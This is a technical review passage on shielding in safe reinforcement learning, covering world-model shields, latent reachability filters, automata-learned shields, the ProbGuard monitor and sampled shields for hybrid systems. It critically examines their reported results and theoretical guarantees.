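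One likely cause is that the shield permits some risk. If the car would go over the edge only after its controls stuck three times in a row, the probability would be 0.5³, or 12.5%, which the listed threshold of 15% allows. Another likely cause is sampling error. For this task, He and colleagues list ten imagined futures, though their discussion mentions 20. With ten, the shield allows an action if at most one future is unsafe. Even with a perfect model, an action with a true risk of 30%, twice the threshold, would pass this check about 15% of the time with ten futures and about 11% of the time with 20.

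### Looking further ahead with safety critics

Latent shielding predicted only two steps ahead in the grid world and six in the driving task. Longer predictions are less reliable, as the n-step error bound implies, because every step after the first is predicted from an earlier prediction instead of a real observation.

Goodall and Belardinelli try to avoid this problem in their method, approximate model-based shielding. Their shield simulates 15 steps and estimates the danger beyond them with a safety critic, a network that predicts the total future cost of following the agent's usual policy from a given state. Each safe state has a cost of 0 and each violation has a cost of 10, discounted by 0.3% per step. Another network predicts the cost of each simulated state. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a predicted cost can take any value, so the model can spread the cost of a crash over several steps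 when the timing of the crash is uncertain.

The shield adds up the discounted costs of an imagined future, using the critic's estimate for everything from the 15th step onwards. It counts the future as safe if the total is below

10 × 0.997²⁹ ≈ 9.17,

which is the discounted cost of a single violation at step 30. If every cost is either 0 or 10, a total below 9.17 proves that there was no violation in the first 30 steps.

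However, the critic estimates an average, and the proof does not work for averages. Suppose every imagined future reaches step 15 safely, but the agent then has an even chance of crashing within the next few steps. An accurate critic will put the future cost at about 5. Since 5 is less than 9.17, the shield counts all the futures as safe and estimates the risk at zero, when it is actually 50%. Without earlier costs, the critic can trigger an intervention only if a violation is more than about 90% certain by step 15. It can therefore detect the conveyor belt that carries the robot into the acid, but it can miss a 50% chance of a crash.

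The critics also learn from futures simulated by the same world model, so its errors carry over into their estimates. With the critics, the shield doesn't have to simulate another 15 steps each time it checks an action. Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower estimate to keep the shield from being too cautious. An underestimate is the more dangerous error because it lets the agent continue.

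Their fallback is a second policy, trained in the world model to minimise cost and ignore reward. This is better than acting at random, but a single error in the world model can disable both the check and the backup policy. If the model fails to represent a small laser beam, the shield doesn't predict a hit, and the backup policy gets no signal to dodge the beam, even if something else activates it. The check estimates only the risk of continuing with the usual policy and does not test whether the backup policy can still escape.

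### Results on five Atari games

An early version appeared in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023). The shield reduced training violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in the shooting game *Assault* and from 15,697 to 4,889 in *Seaquest*. The main study used DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer, on five games. Each agent trained for ten million steps, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action.

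| Game | What counts as a violation | Without shield | With shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | Being hit or overheating the weapon | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| *DoubleDunk* | Leaving the court or shooting before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| *Enduro* | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| *KungFuMaster* | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
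| *Seaquest* | Surfacing without a diver, being hit or running out of oxygen | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

The shielded agent had fewer violations than the unshielded one in every game, and its best score was about as high or higher. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that safety and reward are probably correlated in these games, which need not be true elsewhere. In *Enduro* and *KungFuMaster*, the version that learned from penalties instead of using a shield had more violations than plain DreamerV3.

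They trained only one agent of each type per game, so the results do not show how much the counts would vary between runs. In *Seaquest*, the shielded agent's best score was lower than the unshielded agent's in the earlier study (7,040 against 11,400) but far higher in the later one (145,550 against 4,860). The two studies used different versions of Dreamer and different rules about surfacing, but with one run per agent, it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal was due to chance.

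The shield was least effective in *Enduro*, a car race. The shielded agent still had a violation about once every 76 steps. Two unshielded agents that do not use a world model, Rainbow (108,000 violations) and IQN (129,012), had fewer. Goodall and Belardinelli have no clear explanation, but they suggest that DreamerV3, the shielded agent's learning algorithm, may be less suited to this game. In *KungFuMaster*, by contrast, Rainbow had 612,762 violations, 56 times as many as the shielded agent.

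Permitted risk could explain some of these violations. The shield allows a 10% risk of a violation over 30 steps. An agent that took this full risk in every 30-step period would commit about 33,000 violations in ten million steps. The total was four times as high in *Enduro* and a third as high in *KungFuMaster*. This comparison is rough, because one crash may count as a violation at several steps and the shield applies its limit anew at every step.

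The poor results on *Enduro* could have come from the model mispredicting the other cars, the cost network missing the danger, or the backup policy steering badly. A shield with an exact model would have helped to separate these causes, as it did in the grid world. Goodall and Belardinelli left it out because they considered both conventional shielding and look-ahead in the real simulator too unwieldy to use throughout training.

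### What the sample-size theorem requires

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that their risk estimate is accurate under certain conditions. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is within ε of the true risk if the world model is accurate enough and the shield imagines at least

m = (2 / ε²) · ln(2 / δ)

futures. For the Atari games they chose ε = 0.09 and m = 512. Solving for δ gives 0.25, so the theorem guarantees only about 75% confidence in each check. For 99% confidence it would require 1,309 futures.

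Goodall and Belardinelli nevertheless list δ as 0.01, citing but not stating a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. Their earlier Atari paper gives roughly 0.1 for the same settings. Counting only overestimates halves the theorem's δ to about 0.13, close to the Atari paper's figure.

A direct calculation gives a much better result than any of these bounds. The shield allows an action only if at least 99% of the 512 imagined futures are safe, so at most five can be unsafe. The theorem splits the 9-point error allowance equally between sampling and the model, 4.5 points each. Sampling therefore causes a dangerous mistake only if the risk according to the model is above 5.5% and the shield finds five or fewer unsafe futures. At a risk of 5.5%, about 28 futures would be unsafe on average, and the chance of finding five or fewer is less than one in a million. The sample is large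 enough for this decision, provided that the shield classifies each imagined future correctly.

The condition on the model is much harder to meet. Because of the missing factor of two in the proof, the printed limit of 0.3 percentage points per step should be ε / 2n, or 0.15 points. At that level of accuracy, even rare events matter. If a crash has a 0.15% probability in some state, an agent that visits the state 1,000 times still has a 22% chance of never seeing a crash there.

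Another of their theorems gives the amount of data that would guarantee such accuracy in a small grid world with four actions and four possible next positions. For 95% confidence in a single state, each action would need about 46 million trials. This is a worst-case figure, but even by ordinary statistics, measuring a 50% probability to within 0.15 percentage points with 95% confidence takes over 400,000 trials. The Atari agents had ten million steps in total, spread over a very large number of different screens.

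The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state, which an Atari agent cannot. Goodall and Belardinelli extend it by assuming that the latent state captures everything relevant in the agent's past observations. Under this assumption, the error in predicting the real state is no larger than the error in predicting the latent state, which DreamerV3 is trained to reduce. But if the encoder leaves a small laser beam out of the latent state, the model can predict its own latent states perfectly and still miss the danger. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that the shield's predictions are reliable. Training also reduces the average error on the data the agent has collected, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the error in every state.

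### Shielding simulated robots

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) moved from Atari games to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small vehicle with continuous controls uses camera images to find a series of green markers while avoiding hazardous areas and, in one task, fragile vases. The shortest route often leads through a hazard, so safety and reward conflict more than in the Atari games.

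The original method's returns varied widely here. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies were working against each other. The usual policy drives towards a marker through a hazard until the shield intervenes and the backup policy brakes. Once the predicted danger has passed, the usual policy regains control and heads for the hazard again.

This behaviour would also give a wrong model many more chances to cause a violation. If the shield misses the danger on one approach in a thousand, a robot that approaches the hazard once per episode will enter it in 0.1% of episodes. With the same model, a robot that approaches it 100 times per episode will enter it in about 9.5% of episodes.

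Goodall and Belardinelli responded by training the usual policy to avoid predicted costs as well. The simplest version subtracts the predicted future cost from the reward. Another gives less weight to rewards that follow a risky action, and a third largely ignores rewards from imagined futures that contain a violation. They ran all three with the shield and compared them with an unshielded DreamerV3 agent whose penalty for violations adjusts itself during training. Each result is an average over five runs.

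| Task | Training frames | Violations with shield | Violations with penalties only | Return with shield | Return with penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 to 13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3 to 18.2 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 to 30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2 to 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 to 14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9 to 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded robots had 41% to 63% fewer violations, and this is better evidence than the single Atari runs because it comes from five runs. But the shielded robots also reached fewer markers, and a robot that covers less ground will probably meet fewer hazards. The shielded agents also learned from a different kind of penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shield.

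Most violations seem to happen early in training. On PointGoal1, one shielded version had 13,937 violations in the runs of one million frames. Goodall and Belardinelli report 17,049 for the same version in runs of ten million. If both sets of runs started in the same way, only about 3,100 violations occurred in the last nine million frames, and the rate fell to about a fortieth of its early level. The world model, the backup policy and the usual policy all improve as training continues, so the drop cannot be attributed to the world model alone. The penalties-only agent improved too, from 24,996 violations in the first million frames to about 21,000 in the next nine million.

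In the longer runs, the average return with the simplest penalty fell to 16.6, while the two more elaborate versions reached 19.5 and 18.7. A shield that works well early in training can thus leave the agent with an unstable policy later.

### Unfamiliar actions that look safe

Some failures are hard to define as well as predict. An engineer can measure a robot's distance from an obstacle, but there is no such simple measure of how close a robot is to spilling an open cup of liquid, and the liquid is hard to simulate accurately. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) handles such cases with latent safety filters, which learn both the dynamics and the definition of failure from observations such as camera images.

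The method adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. It usually requires equations of motion or an accurate simulator, and the latent version uses a world model instead. A learned classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. In its basic form, reachability analysis then looks for a function V that satisfies

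V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where the maximum runs over all available actions and z′ is the predicted next state. V(z) is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model. A filter can let the robot's usual policy act while V stays safely above zero, and otherwise choose the action with the highest V.

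Unlike the shields of He and colleagues and of Goodall and Belardinelli, this calculation has no fixed horizon and does not assume that the robot will follow its usual policy. It works backwards from failures, as the early hand-written shields did, so a mistake in the classifier can also affect the values of earlier states. If the classifier gives a spill on a white table a positive score, V can be positive in every state that leads to that spill, in which case the filter will not intervene in any of them.

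Choosing the action with the highest predicted safety also tends to select actions whose safety the model overestimates. Suppose that the cup is already tipping and no available action can prevent a spill. The model correctly predicts the results of the common actions in its training data. Another 20 actions are missing from that data, and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting a safe outcome for each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is predicted to be safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A single such error makes V positive, so the filter treats the state as recoverable and lets the robot enter it. When the filter intervenes, it selects the misjudged action.

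More data from normal operation may not correct these errors. A careful operator rarely lets a cup tip, so the recordings contain few examples of the states in which the filter has to act. The world model's training can also hide the errors. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance* uses two types of world model, Dreamer's and DINO-WM. DINO-WM is trained by teacher forcing, meaning it predicts each step from real recorded data. To predict several steps ahead, it has to use its own predictions instead, and small errors can lead it into latent states unlike any in the recordings.

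The shields that follow the usual policy are less prone to this problem, because that policy mostly chooses actions the agent has tried before. The problem can still occur because both the usual policy and the backup policy learn inside the world model and can come to prefer actions whose danger the model underestimates.

A shield can reduce the danger by treating an action as unsafe whenever the model's prediction of its outcome is too uncertain. Goodall and Belardinelli mention an established way to measure this uncertainty, which is to train an ensemble of networks on the same dynamics and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The warning fails if all the networks make the same mistake, and a shield that rejects every unfamiliar action may also reject the only one that would have prevented the violation.

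## Models learned from recorded runs

A world model's states are lists of numbers inside a neural network, so nobody can check its transitions one by one. Automata learning also builds a model from the agent's own experience, but this model has explicit states and transitions, so a shield can use it in the same calculations as a hand-written one. The main difficulty is finding the states. A recorded run contains only the agent's actions and observations, so the learning program has to determine which moments in different runs correspond to the same state.

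### How merging works and how it goes wrong

The program first arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they first differ. The tree reproduces the recorded runs exactly but cannot predict the result of a new sequence of actions. The program therefore merges points in the tree whose recorded futures are similar, treating them as one state and pooling their data. In a deterministic environment, two points should not be merged if the same later actions led to different observations. In a random environment, they should not be merged if the frequencies of those observations differ by more than chance would explain.

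For example, suppose a drone flies through two gaps between buildings, and its sensors can't tell the gaps apart. It has crashed once in 100 flights through the sheltered gap and once in five flights through the windy one. If the gaps were equally risky, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the two crashes happened in the windy gap. A learning algorithm that tests for a difference at the usual 5% level would therefore merge the gaps into one state. That state has two crashes in 105 flights, an estimated risk of 1.9%, so a shield with a 10% threshold lets the drone into the windy gap even if the true risk there is 20%.

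A transition that never occurred in the drone's recorded flights can have the same effect without any merge. If the true risk of a crash is 20% per flight, there is a 33% chance that five flights include no crash, and a model based only on those flights would omit the danger.

A shield that is too cautious can stay wrong for longer than one that is too lenient. A lenient shield allows more flights through the windy gap, and data from the resulting crashes eventually corrects the model. But if the program merges a safe gap with a dangerous one and the shield blocks both, the drone collects no more data that could distinguish them.

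### Dynamic shielding

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) relearn the model while the agent trains and regularly rebuild the shield from it. The model is a game between the agent and the environment, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' shield. The method assumes that the agent's and the environment's choices together fully determine the result, so Waga and colleagues removed all other randomness from their test tasks.

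The usual construction of a shield would block any action missing from the model, because the model contains no safe outcome for it. Early in training, this would rule out almost every action. Waga and colleagues therefore treat untried actions as safe. The shield blocks an action once the model contains a single environment response to it that leads to a violation, even if other responses were harmless.

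Waga and colleagues also found that the standard merging algorithm merged too readily when it had little data. Their version merges two points only if the records from both share a sequence of moves and results of a minimum length. This minimum is roughly the number of steps an average episode leaves unused divided by the number it uses, capped at five. In a task with a limit of 45 steps, it is 4 when the average episode lasts 9 steps and only 0.25 when it lasts 36. The program therefore merges more readily as episodes grow longer, which often means that the agent is failing less. They leave a closer study of this rule to future work.

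In this design, merging can only make the shield stricter than it would be with the unmerged record, because the merged model must still reproduce every recorded violation and untried actions already count as safe. A violation during training therefore usually means that the fatal transition was missing from the record and no merge had added it from a similar situation. The error is in the model's set of possible successors.

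Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each. They compared it with unshielded training and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns an MDP without merging any observations. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour, on average, in every task, but the size of the improvement varied greatly. In a car-racing game, unshielded agents averaged 180 episodes in which the car left the road and kept spinning. Dynamic shielding had about 77% fewer such episodes than unshielded training and about 70% fewer than safe padding. In a 5 × 5 grid, where a robot had to avoid the walls and a second, randomly moving robot, agents averaged 6,996 failed episodes without a shield, 7,322 with safe padding and 5,623 with dynamic shielding.

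The shielded robot in the grid still failed about once every 18 steps. One likely reason is that the shield's model received data only on whether the robot had hit a wall or the other robot, so it had to infer both positions from the history of moves. If each robot has four possible moves, three steps can produce 4,096 different histories. The histories leading to many dangerous situations would therefore have been missing from the recorded runs.

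The size of the grid confirms that the shield often failed to recognise a known danger. The agent could observe 625 situations, so even with five moves to choose from, there were at most 3,125 combinations of situation and move. At least 2,498 of the 5,623 failures must therefore have repeated a combination that had already failed.

Safe padding used the agent's full observations but could not apply what it learned in one situation to another. It also classified a state as safe only if every action there was safe. According to Waga and colleagues, it often had no safe action available, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield. Failures therefore came from this fallback as well as from gaps in the model.

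Merging let the dynamic shield block some actions before the agent had tried them in a given situation, but it could also make the shield block useful ones. Waga and colleagues tested the best controller from each training run for 30 episodes. In four tasks, the controllers from every method had no undesired episodes. The table gives the share of safe episodes in the other three.

| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shielding |
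|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: carry a passenger without hitting barriers | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| Sidewalk: reach a goal without entering the road | 93% | 89% | 89% |
| Grid with a second robot | 80% | 85% | 73% |

In the grid, the controllers trained with dynamic shielding also earned the lowest reward. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration there by wrongly generalizing from past failures to safe situations.

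Waga and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation once the learned model covers all the behaviour of the real system. The shield can keep the model from becoming that complete, because the agent gathers no data on blocked actions. Waga and colleagues say the shield still becomes safe in the long run if the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. In doing so, the agent will take some unsafe actions that the shield allows because they have not been recorded yet.

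### Learned shields on slippery grids

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to environments where an action can have several outcomes. Agents cross grids with pits and slippery tiles, and a move on a slippery tile may carry the agent in the wrong direction. The grids have three types of layout, each in eight sizes. Every agent trains for 30,000 episodes. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all the runs so far and builds a new shield.

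The first model has a single state in which every action is harmless, so the first 1,000 episodes are unprotected. In later models, an untried action leaves the agent in the same state, so it also looks harmless. For the final shield, used after training, Tappler and colleagues propose treating every untried action as a violation. They don't do this during training because the agent would be unable to explore.

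In the "zigzag" grids, the direct route to the goal crosses slippery tiles beside the pits. Tappler and colleagues plot the violations instead of listing the numbers, but their description of the fourth-smallest grid gives the main stages:

- At first, both the shielded and the unshielded agents consistently fell into pits.
- After about 7,000 episodes, the shielded agents began to reach the goal and their violations fell. The unshielded agents took about twice as long.
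- The shielded agents' average return rose above zero after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for the unshielded agents.

The improvement started earlier with the shield but was more gradual. In the two largest zigzag grids, the unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In the largest grid, the number of violations by shielded agents varied widely between repetitions until the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that some of the learned models may not have captured enough information about safety.

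The second type of layout had walls and pits across the shortest paths and fewer slippery tiles. In the largest of these grids, the shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes. The unshielded agents had not done so after 30,000 episodes.

Shielding made hardly any difference in the three smallest grids of either type. In the small walled grids, the learned MDP had slightly more states than the grid had tiles. The shield's model received only the type of terrain and which neighbouring tiles were pits, not the agent's position. Different tiles could therefore look the same, and the program needed extra states to tell them apart by their histories. The agent's own table of positions was at least as compact, so the agent could learn the dangers just as quickly. Shielding had no clear benefit at any size in a third type of layout, which had slippery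 shortcuts, perhaps because the best paths ran farther from the pits.

These experiments do not show how many of the falls were due to model error, because the shield also allowed some risk by design and Tappler and colleagues did not test a shield with an exact model for comparison. The shield looked only two steps ahead and allowed any action whose chance of staying safe was at least 95% of the best available. Even when a completely safe action existed, it allowed actions with a 5% risk, and these risks add up over an episode.

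### Whether the learner has to experience violations

Tappler et al. acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee safety, because "the agent needs to experience some safety violations" to learn what is dangerous. He et al. accept the same limitation for shields based on world models. Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, also call the safety risks of training without prior knowledge unavoidable.

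Shields that learn their models from recorded runs can permit violations partly because they start without a model. Two environments can be identical except that one untried action is fatal in the first and harmless in the second, and all the data collected so far will fit both. A shield that allows the action will permit a violation in the first environment, and a shield that blocks it will give up a harmless and perhaps necessary action in the second. No learning algorithm can avoid this choice without outside information.

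The number of violations, however, depends on the method. In Waga and colleagues' grid, the agent repeated moves that had already failed in the same situation, so the repeated failures revealed no new danger. Some may still have been unavoidable, if every available move had failed there before.

On the slippery grids, the designers also left useful knowledge out of the model. The shield's input indicated when there was a pit to the agent's right. If the designers had added the rule that moving right usually leads to the tile on the right, the shield could have blocked the most obvious falls from the first episode. Only the probabilities of slipping would have been left to learn.

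The agent could have learned some of those probabilities safely by slipping on similar terrain away from the pits. The merging method prevents this because it merges only states with the same observation, and a tile beside a pit produces a different observation from the same terrain elsewhere. The agent therefore has to be beside a pit to learn how likely it is to slip there. A model that represented terrain and pits separately could avoid this weakness of the chosen state description.

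Earlier logs or a simulator could also supply examples of violations before the agent starts training. Using these examples would cause no new harm, but they would be useful only if the environment they came from resembled the new one.

### States that combine different situations

A model can also lose information before its probabilities are estimated. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built shields that could override the usual controller of simulated traffic lights to balance the queues. The possible changes in the queues were known in advance, and the program estimated their probabilities from the traffic. To keep the model small, the program initially counted every queue of more than three cars as three.

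Suppose three cars are waiting in the north and 12 in the east. A model with a limit of three cars per direction records three in each, so the queues look balanced and the shield does not intervene. In one experiment, traffic from the east increased sharply after 500 seconds, and the program periodically raised the limit to match the longest queues it had observed. When the penalty for overriding the controller was high, the shield began to intervene only after several of these updates. The limit for the busiest road eventually reached 11 to 14 cars, depending on the penalty. Pranger and colleagues measured waiting times, not safety violations, so the experiment shows that the shield intervened late but not how often unsafe outcomes occurred.

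*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) applies a related method to household agents controlled by a large language model and to a self-driving system. It learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state without separating the agent's choices from the environment's responses. Its monitor intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

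| Intervention | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.63% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.17% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.20% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.60% |
| Warning | 90% | 14.07% |

The remaining unsafe outcomes could have occurred even if the chain were exact. A monitor that stops the agent below 90% could then still let up to 10% of runs end in a violation, and one that stops it below 30% could let up to 70% do so. All four rates measured with stopping are within these limits. The rate at the strictest setting was low partly because the monitor ended tasks early, and the agent completed only 10.42% of them. With warnings, the rate exceeded 10%, but the agent could ignore them, so the fallback may have failed even where the prediction was right.

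In the driving tests, the monitor issued a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, which Wang and Wei count as a 100% detection rate. But with thresholds of 30% and 50%, one warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. The monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for each check, so it effectively missed this violation. With a 70% threshold, the warning came 15.15 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. Only the 30% threshold produced no false alarms.

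Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculated that estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and at least 530 for the household tasks. The driving model treats any transition missing from its 30 runs as impossible. The household model avoids this error by adding one imaginary observation of every transition the designers consider possible.

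The household example also shows that a state description can leave out the most important information. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The model's states record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes have passed. An agent that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine, and the chain assigns both the same risk. Recording more runs would only give a more precise average of the two risks. Wang and Wei acknowledge that a coarse description can omit delayed effects and other dependence on the past, and that their statistical guarantees do not cover this error.

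## Sampled and fitted models of continuous systems

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a shield cannot list every state. The usual solution is to divide the range of each quantity into intervals, which splits the plane of positions and speeds into small squares, or cells. The shield stores one set of allowed actions for each cell. Because this set applies to every state in the cell, each allowed action has to be safe even from the worst of them. Building the shield therefore requires finding every cell that the car could reach from anywhere inside the current one.

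Calculating these cells exactly is hard even for simple hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt (2022) tried to do so for a bouncing ball. The algebra worked while the ball was in the air, but once a bounce was possible, the software returned intermediate equations hundreds of lines long, so Brorholt used simulation instead.

### Sampling each cell

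In the ball task, a computer player keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it from above with a hammer. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to swing, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce, and the player fails if it comes almost to rest on the ground. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, build a shield for such systems in four steps:

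1. Divide the state space into cells of equal size.
2. Place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, which makes n² points for the ball.
3. Simulate every action from every point until the next decision, and record the cells where the simulations end.
4. Solve the result as a game with Alshiekh and colleagues' backward calculation, which marks a cell as lost if no choice of actions can guarantee safety from there.

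The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead to a lost cell, according to the table of recorded successors.

If chance affects the outcome, the samples can either cover the random quantity as an extra dimension or use only its worst value, which for the ball is the weakest bounce. Using only the worst value requires the designer to know which value that is. If a stronger bounce could bring the ball up when the player cannot hit it, samples with only the weakest bounce would miss the danger.

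Every successor that the program records can occur, so the table's only possible errors are missing successors. The method also counts a run as safe if the state is safe at every decision, even if it is unsafe in between. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and decides every 0.1 seconds could pass through a thin wall between two decisions.

### Dangers between the samples

Suppose an action is dangerous from 2% of a cell's area. If the program picked its starting points at random, 16 samples would miss the dangerous part with probability 0.98¹⁶, or 72%. With 100 samples, the probability would be 13%.

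With evenly spaced points, by contrast, the result depends on the shape and position of the dangerous part. A square part would have sides about 14% as long as the cell's. The gaps in a 10 × 10 grid are smaller than that, so the grid always finds the square, but a 4 × 4 grid can miss it. A strip across the whole cell would be only 2% as wide as the cell, and the 10 × 10 grid misses it in about 80% of the possible positions. Repeating the test with the same grid would not help. Neighbouring cells use the same pattern of points, so the grid can miss a strip that runs through a whole row of cells.

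A grid that includes the corners of a cell includes the starting points of the most extreme outcomes while the ball is in the air, because the ball's next height and velocity are then linear functions of the current ones. It also includes a dangerous point whenever a straight line separates the dangerous part of the cell from the rest, because that part contains at least one corner.

Jumps can spoil this advantage. If two balls start from nearly the same state, one may hit the ground just before the next decision and the other just after it. At that decision, the first ball is already moving up while the second is still falling, so they are in cells far apart. A few samples may all produce one of these outcomes and miss the other.

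Even so, a missed successor seldom causes a violation. The successor must be a lost cell, and the agent must take the action from the part of the starting cell that the samples missed. If any other sample from that cell reached a lost cell with the same action, the shield blocks the action anyway. Brorholt compared shields computed with 16 and 256 points per cell and found differences in only 88 of 520,000 cells. The denser samples made the shield stricter, so the sparser ones had missed some dangers.

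Brorholt and colleagues measured the omissions by simulating one step from each of 100 million random states of the ball. With three points per dimension and cells no larger than 1 unit, the table contained the cell reached more than 99% of the time. A 120-second game includes 1,200 decisions, so at exactly 99%, about 12 transitions per game would be missing from the table.

### One unsafe shield and several unusable ones

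To see whether omissions led to violations, they ran each shield for a million episodes with an agent that acts at random. Besides the ball, they tested a car following another, an electrical converter that must keep its output voltage within limits, and an oil pump that must neither overfill nor empty a tank.

| System | Cell size | Samples per dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 2 | Unsafe run found |
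| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 4, 8 or 16 | No violations |
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 | No violations |
| Car following | 1 | 2 | Starting state judged unsafe |
| Car following | 0.5 | Up to 4 | No violations |
| Converter | 0.05 | 2 | No violations |
| Converter | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | Starting state judged unsafe |
| Converter | 0.02 or 0.01 | 2, 3 or 4 | No violations |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 2 | Starting state judged unsafe |
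| Oil pump | 0.1 | 2, 3 or 4 | No violations |

Only the ball's shield with the larger cells and four samples per cell let the agent reach an unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues do not trace the failure to a particular cell. The tests used the same simulator that had supplied the samples, so the likely cause is a successor state that the samples missed. Increasing the number of samples to sixteen per cell removed the problem and added only 24 seconds to the computation.

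When the program judged the starting state unsafe, the shield was useless rather than dangerous. Large cells group safe states with unsafe ones, so the program treats them all as unsafe. It then marks earlier states as unsafe if every action there could lead to an unsafe cell, until no action at the start counts as safe.

For the converter, with cells of 0.05 and two samples per dimension, the program found a strategy that was safe according to its table of successors. With three or four samples it found none, so the extra samples must have revealed successors missing from the first table. Yet the shield built from that table passed a million test runs without a violation, so a clean test does not prove that the table of successors is complete.

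An exact method calculates a region certain to contain every possible outcome, but it takes much longer than sampling. The program JuliaReach, which uses such a method, took 41 hours to produce a shield for the ball. Sampling with the same cell size and 16 points per cell took 19 minutes. Sampling also needs much more computation as the number of dimensions grows, because both the number of cells and the number of points in each cell multiply. Four samples per dimension make 16 points per cell in two dimensions and 4,096 in six.

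### What a million clean runs prove

If each run has a probability p of containing a violation, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, so after N runs without a violation, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/N. This upper bound is about 3% after a hundred clean runs and about three in a million after a million.

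Brorholt and colleagues use 99% confidence, which raises the limit to about five violations per million runs. This agrees with the safety probability of at least 99.9995% that they list for the car, the converter and the pump. For the ball they list 99.9999%, or at most one violation per million runs, but a million runs are too few to show that. A shield that averaged one violation per million runs would still have a 37% chance of producing none in a million runs. Ruling out that rate with 99% confidence would take about five million runs without a violation.

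The limit applies only to the agent used in the test. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and so would hardly test the shield. But in the car task the reward lies close to danger, so a trained agent may test the shield harder than a random one.

A test designed to provoke failures can find errors that random runs would miss. In another of Brorholt's tasks, a player has to cover a distance before time runs out by moving either slowly or fast. One simulation setting makes the player request the slow move every time, and another gives every move its worst outcome. Together they force the shield to intervene as often as possible. Such a test is easy to design when the riskiest move is obvious, but much harder to design for a converter or a car in traffic.

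The tests and the samples came from the same simulator, so the results measure the error due to cells and samples but don't show whether a real ball would behave like the simulated one.

### Straight-line models with a short look-ahead

If nobody has a reliable simulator, a program can fit the dynamics to data from the agent's own training. Neural world models do this too, but their predictions are hard to analyse. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, use a piecewise linear function, which is made up of flat pieces. Their method, SPICE, simplifies it further around the current state x and the proposed action u, so that the next state is

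x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ,

where A, B and c are fixed numbers and each part of the error Δ lies between −ε and ε. The shield then works backwards from the safety specification to find the weakest precondition, meaning the least restrictive condition on the actions that guarantees safety for the next few steps. If the proposed action does not meet it, the shield picks the closest action that does.

One of their examples is a car travelling at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1. An acceleration of a changes its speed by 0.1a, with an error of up to 0.01. Looking one step ahead, the shield requires 0.9 + 0.1a + 0.01 ≤ 1, so it allows accelerations up to 0.9. If the true error can reach 0.03, a car accelerating at 0.9 may end up over the limit, at 1.02, even though the shield's calculation was correct.

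The method calculates ε from the gap between the simplified function and the learned model. It does not measure the gap between the learned model and the real environment, which the safety theorem assumes is also small with high probability.

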